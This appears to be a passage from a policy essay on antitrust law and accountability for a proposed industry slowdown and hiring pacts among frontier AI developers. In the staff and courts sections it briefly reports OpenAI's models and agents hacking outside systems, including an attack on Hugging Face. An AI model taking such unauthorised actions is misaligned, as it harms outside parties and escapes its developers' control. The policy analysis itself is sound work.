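OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in a joint slowdown, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News,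 2026) describes resistance from President Trump.

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs say the agreement makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times their proven losses.

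The complaint relies only on public statements and press reports, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they intended to go ahead anyway. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because sincere concern is no defence after *Professional Engineers*.

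The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove an agreement. If one company announces a policy and another independently decides to copy it, neither has broken Section 1. The companies can say this happened with the evaluators. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a speed limit. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

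By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a controlled pace at the frontier. A binding law would avoid the problem in *Buist*, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

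### Why a hiring pact would be harder to defend

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. The first column of results below follows Felstead's analysis of four versions of a pause, and the second applies the same reasoning to hiring.

| Version | Pause in development | Limit on hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Little risk | Little risk |
| Each company has its own contract with a shared auditor, who can trigger a pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement | No obvious equivalent |
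| The companies agree directly | High risk of outright condemnation | High risk of outright condemnation, and possibly criminal charges |
| A law requires it | Lawful | Lawful |

A pause can start when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and end when its developer has fixed the problem. An outside auditor can check both, which gives a court some reason to believe that the companies are controlling a danger and not simply protecting their profits. Developers would have no comparable test for when to stop hiring from one another or when to start again, so a court would lack this evidence of their motives.

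A hiring pact is also a much less direct way to reduce risk than a pact on pace. Even if a court would hear a safety defence, the developers would have to prove each of the first three premises of the safety argument. A pact on pace would not depend on most of them. With that alternative available, the developers would find it difficult to argue that a limit on hiring was necessary.

Recruitment may even improve safety. In the November essay, Amodei says that many people chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few candidates do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and it does not show how much the other companies changed. But lawyers for the researchers could quote it against any no-hire pact that Anthropic joined,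 since the pact would prevent people already working at member companies from applying the same pressure.

The harm from a hiring pact would be easier to prove, too. A researcher can compare pay before and after the pact, or compare it with pay at companies outside the pact, while a subscriber to an AI product would have to estimate how good the product would have been without the slowdown. If 2,000 researchers each lost $800,000 a year, the figure from the earlier example of a missing bidder, treble damages would come to $4.8 billion for each year of the pact.

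The effect on smaller companies could also count against a hiring pact. The newsletter The Code archived a post, written from Anthropic's point of view, that says the company wants to slow only the very best models and leave those catching up unrestricted. Such a pact would help challengers, and a simple no-hire pact might too. But pacts that could reduce the number of frontier developers would do so by hurting challengers, which a court would count as a further harm to competition.

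### What lawful cooperation could include

Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants the law to allow cooperation on safety without exempting AI developers from competition law in general. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* lists joint safety testing, sharing incident reports, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, pausing development and setting standards. It does not list limits on hiring, and none of its proposals fits them well.

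Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act already requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and lets those ventures limit damages to the actual loss, but it doesn't protect agreements that restrict output or divide markets. The amendment would allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce risk, if the companies agree on them through a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. A general no-hire pact would probably still be excluded as a division of markets, and no specific danger triggers such a pact.

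Another proposal is an exemption for sharing information, modelled on a 2015 law on cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version that would protect companies when they exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. Lending safety researchers to a competitor might count as assistance, but promising not to hire the competitor's staff would not help it deal with any particular risk.

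The DOJ and FTC could also issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several respondents have asked for protection for safety work. The old guidelines offered a safe harbour to research projects that had at least three independent competitors, or to groups with no more than 20% of the market. A group that included most of the frontier developers would have met neither condition. Even with new guidelines, private plaintiffs could still sue, as the consumers did in *Buist*.

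Finally, developers could describe a planned agreement to the DOJ and ask how the department would respond. This "business review" is the most plausible route for a limit on hiring, if the limit is part of a real safety project. The two developers in the earlier example could ask about their promise not to recruit the 40 researchers working on a shared test. They would have a reasonable case, because the promise covers few people, lasts six months and makes the project possible. But such a small, short restriction would not reduce the number of frontier developers or relieve much of the pressure to race.

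## Whether a few secure developers could be held to account

Competition law would probably stop a broad hiring pact, but lawmakers could decide to allow one. If the pact left a few frontier developers safe from new competitors, the market would put less pressure on them to be careful, so other checks would need to be stronger.

A developer is accountable if someone outside its management can demand reasons for what it does and make it pay for doing badly. To judge any arrangement, one has to ask who must answer, to whom, for what, and under what penalty. Three recent American measures differ on all four points:

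| Measure | Who must answer | To whom | For what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Outside auditors and their own boards | Whether their safety controls work | None |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic | The Commerce Department | Security risks from two models | Loss of access to the models for all foreign nationals |
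| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | New York State | Publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

According to Gan, the Accord asks each company for four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies don't have to publish the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

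### Customers, rivals and staff

Customers can punish a developer by switching to another, so they lose power when there are fewer developers. It is less clear how much this matters for safety. In a September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But a subscriber can't tell from using a chatbot how carefully its developer guards unreleased models, and an accident that harms strangers may not affect the subscriber at all. Large business customers can ask harder questions, and they would lose more if they had no other developer to switch to.

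Rivals can find faults in one another's models and have a commercial reason to publicise them, but companies that rely on one another to keep a pact may prefer to stay quiet. At the White House in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one". A small group has some reason to discipline its own members, since a disaster at one of three companies would turn the public against the other two. But it could do so privately, and outsiders might never learn what had gone wrong.

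Staff are often the first to know about a danger, and a hiring restraint directly weakens them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the Accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of the warnings only because the newspaper saw company emails.

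In the earlier example of a missing bidder, the pact increases how much a researcher can expect to lose by speaking up. If developer B is free to bid, the researcher earns $2.8 million at A and could get $2.6 million elsewhere, so being fired costs $200,000 a year. Under the pact, the researcher earns $2 million and could get only $1 million elsewhere, so being fired costs $1 million a year. If speaking up carries a 20% chance of dismissal, its expected cost rises from $40,000 to $200,000 a year, even though the researcher's salary is lower.

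California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. This makes it riskier for a company to punish an employee, but it does not give the employee another job. Employees who stay longer under a pact may also understand a system's faults better, though that helps outsiders only if those employees are willing to talk.

### Courts, regulators and legislatures

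Courts can make developers pay for harm they have already done. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs say that the attack broke a California law on computer access, and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Duball also reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

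Lawsuits work better against rich companies. If a start-up with $200 million in assets causes $5 billion of damage, its victims recover at most 4%, and the start-up has little financial reason to worry about the rest. A large incumbent could pay in full. But courts often judge whether a company took enough care by looking at what similar companies do. If there are only two and both follow the same unsafe practice, it may look normal to a court. And no lawsuit could compensate anyone for a catastrophe that killed most people.

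Regulators gain the most from concentration, because examining a frontier model takes scarce experts a long time. The Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. If such a centre had 60 people who could do this work, it could assign 12 to each of five developers, or 20 to each of three. But with fewer companies to compare, it would be harder for the centre to tell whether a developer is right when it says a precaution is impossible.

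Legislatures can impose penalties that the Accord lacks, but a concentrated industry can resist such penalties more easily than a fragmented one. Suppose a safety law would cost the industry $1 billion a year, and a lobbying campaign that was sure to defeat it would cost $300 million. With five equal developers, defeating the law would save each of them $200 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. With two, it would save each of them $500 million, so either would pay for the campaign alone.

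Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in the technology had made earlier proposals obsolete. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects hearings and subpoenas.

The states acted first. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York rules listed in the table and notes that California already requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These laws are binding, but New York's penalty is small relative to developers' revenue. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic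 takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### The case for a few secure developers

A small number of companies can agree on a common rule more easily, and in Gan's model a common rule is worth far more than the loss of a developer. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of accepting a rule, and one refusal blocks it. Five developers would all accept 33% of the time, while three would all accept 51% of the time. Real decisions are not independent, but a smaller group still has fewer possible holdouts.

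A restriction on one developer is also easier to sustain when users have fewer substitutes. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the June action against Anthropic was hard to maintain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. If a restriction is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, each additional developer that has the capability is another source from which it can spread.

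Secure profits could pay for safety work that a struggling company would cut, and they would give a developer more to lose. Suppose a developer could save $1 billion by skipping some tests, but doing so adds a 2% chance that the government shuts it down. If the company expects to earn $20 billion in future, the expected loss is $400 million, so it skips the tests. A secure company that expects to earn $100 billion would run them even if it cared nothing about safety, because its expected loss is $2 billion.

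This is a serious argument, and a better one than the claim that large companies are naturally responsible. It would justify giving up some competition if the profits really went into safety and the threat of a shutdown were believable.

A company is free to spend its profits on computing power or shareholder payouts instead of safety. The direct savings from a hiring pact are also fairly small. If 2,000 researchers each lost $800,000 a year, their employers would save a total of $1.6 billion a year, about 4% of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing and infrastructure. Profits from keeping out newcomers could be much larger, but customers would pay for them.

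Spending on safety could also encourage developers to go faster. In one of Gan's scenarios, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If three developers kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay now prevents less danger, so they raise the share of computing they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement.

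### When governments depend on developers

The threat of a shutdown weakens if the government relies heavily on the secure developer. In the example above, suppose this reliance lowers the chance of a shutdown from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss drops from $2 billion to $500 million, and the developer now skips the tests.

The June action supports both sides. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including those on its own staff, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order showed that the government could take a leading developer's best products off the market almost at once.

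The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A few days earlier, it had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). That suggests the government wanted the model for its own work. Its agencies can turn to another supplier as long as several developers offer similar models, but if there were only two, punishing one would leave the agencies dependent on the other.

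Developers also depended on the government. Bove notes that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares, so it had good reason to avoid a fight. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

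The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing that no law authorises. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that one president could decide in secret which models to release, and could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

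A developer that obeys a president in secret is not accountable to the public. Such control is easier with fewer developers, because officials have fewer companies to pressure and fewer people might refuse. When Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare, the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk". A court found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld another in September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

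More capable AI would make a lack of accountability more dangerous. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns of a "surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". One of the essay's examples is a fully automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. If one or two companies supplied the AI for such a force, anyone who wanted to misuse it would need the cooperation of very few people. Having more developers does not remove this danger, since each is another possible source of the technology, but it makes an exclusive arrangement harder to keep.

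The remedies do not depend on the number of companies. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress whenever a government restricts a model. Amodei proposes safeguards against political favouritism and would limit the government's power to block releases to cases involving four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that good intentions can contain such a power and expects later administrations to use it as a political tool.

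### Incumbents' motives and the effects of their proposals

Leading developers already help to write the rules that will govern them. In August 2026 the White House discussed its framework for reviewing new models with a handful of companies but declined to publish it. Smaller developers feared that "government-approved" models would gain an advantage, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, The Straits Times reports. This does not prove that the companies bought favourable rules, but such influence would be easier to organise if there were fewer companies.

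Critics say that Anthropic's safety proposals also protect its position. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules, and that limits on openly released models would push users towards companies like Anthropic.

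If testing a model cost $20 million, the bill would be about 2% of the $1.1 billion that Ineffable raised, but only 0.05% of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing and infrastructure. Neither share would determine whether a company could reach the frontier. The same bill would ruin a ten-person start-up, so thresholds matter. Amodei's tests would apply only above a certain amount of computing, and New York's law applies only above $500 million of revenue. Most start-ups would fall below both thresholds.

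Open models are a harder case because nobody can reliably withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. A rule that allows the government to reverse a release therefore fits closed models much better, even if the people who wrote it have no wish to harm open ones. The August framework reportedly left open models out. According to Nolan, some people expected the lighter rules to help companies that were catching up, while others thought customers would prefer models with official approval.

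In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a different criticism of Amodei's later call to slow down. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because entry-level staff there can earn around $400,000 and an evaluator on a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. He adds that bank supervisors can work inside the banks they oversee only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

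Amodei's own proposals would supply the government backing Karpf asks for, but not the independence. The June essay proposed compulsory testing by a government agency or government-authorised organisations, and the law he proposed in November included embedded evaluators. One way to make evaluators more independent would be to bar them from joining a company for a year or two after examining it. This would also be a hiring restraint, but it would make developers easier to hold to account. It would make evaluation jobs harder to fill unless they paid better.

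Amodei's sincerity is little evidence of what the proposals would do, because a company's motives don't determine whether a rule it backs will entrench it or prevent a disaster. Judging a rule requires knowing how much danger it removes, how its burden on newcomers compares with its burden on incumbents, and whether a less burdensome rule would remove as much danger. Compulsory tests for very large models do fairly well by these criteria. A no-return pact among employers does badly, because it burdens people who leave for start-ups and doesn't by itself make any model safer.

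Motive matters more where nobody can check what a company does. The state laws leave companies to write their own safety frameworks, and the Accord leaves them to act on their own audits. In those cases, what a company will give up is useful evidence of its motive. Karpf notes that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay selling shares. OpenAI postponed its sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Neither company had given up much money, so these choices are weak evidence of motive.

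### What would outlast a restraint

If a restraint did more harm than good, its members or a court could end it in a day. Some of its effects would then fade fairly quickly. After the Silicon Valley pacts ended, pay at the colluding firms took about two years to recover. Know-how might spread faster, since a few people changing jobs can carry a lot of it. Staff could again threaten to leave, and customers would benefit from renewed competition once developers had put their recruits' knowledge to use.

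Other losses would be permanent or nearly so. The Silicon Valley settlements returned only about 14% of workers' estimated lost pay. A company that a restraint kept from forming could not recover its early years. If Anthropic's founders had been unable to leave OpenAI until 2024, they would have had to raise money and hire researchers after ChatGPT had drawn many competitors into the market. A start-up that formed after a restraint ended would face incumbents with established customers, long contracts for computing power and AI agents that do much of their research.

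Habits and rules can also outlast the measure that produced them. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, but the company's promise to submit its models for testing continued after the controls ended. If a few protected developers wrote the industry's technical standards or became the government's only suppliers, removing the hiring restraint would not undo either. Someone would have to rewrite the standards and find new suppliers, and companies that had grown richer in the meantime would resist.

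The possible benefit is just as lasting. If a restraint slowed development long enough to prevent a catastrophe, the people it saved would still be alive after the restraint ended. That is a strong reason to tolerate temporary losses of pay, and even some permanent damage to competition. But if a restraint led to a catastrophe, by silencing staff or keeping out a more careful developer, that harm would also be permanent.

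Even the temporary effects matter more when the dangerous period is short. In Gan's baseline, it lasts 18 months, less time than Silicon Valley pay took to recover. If a pact ended halfway through, the period might be over before researchers regained their bargaining power or start-ups caught up. A fixed end date would therefore have to come early, and it would offer little protection if the members could renew the pact themselves.
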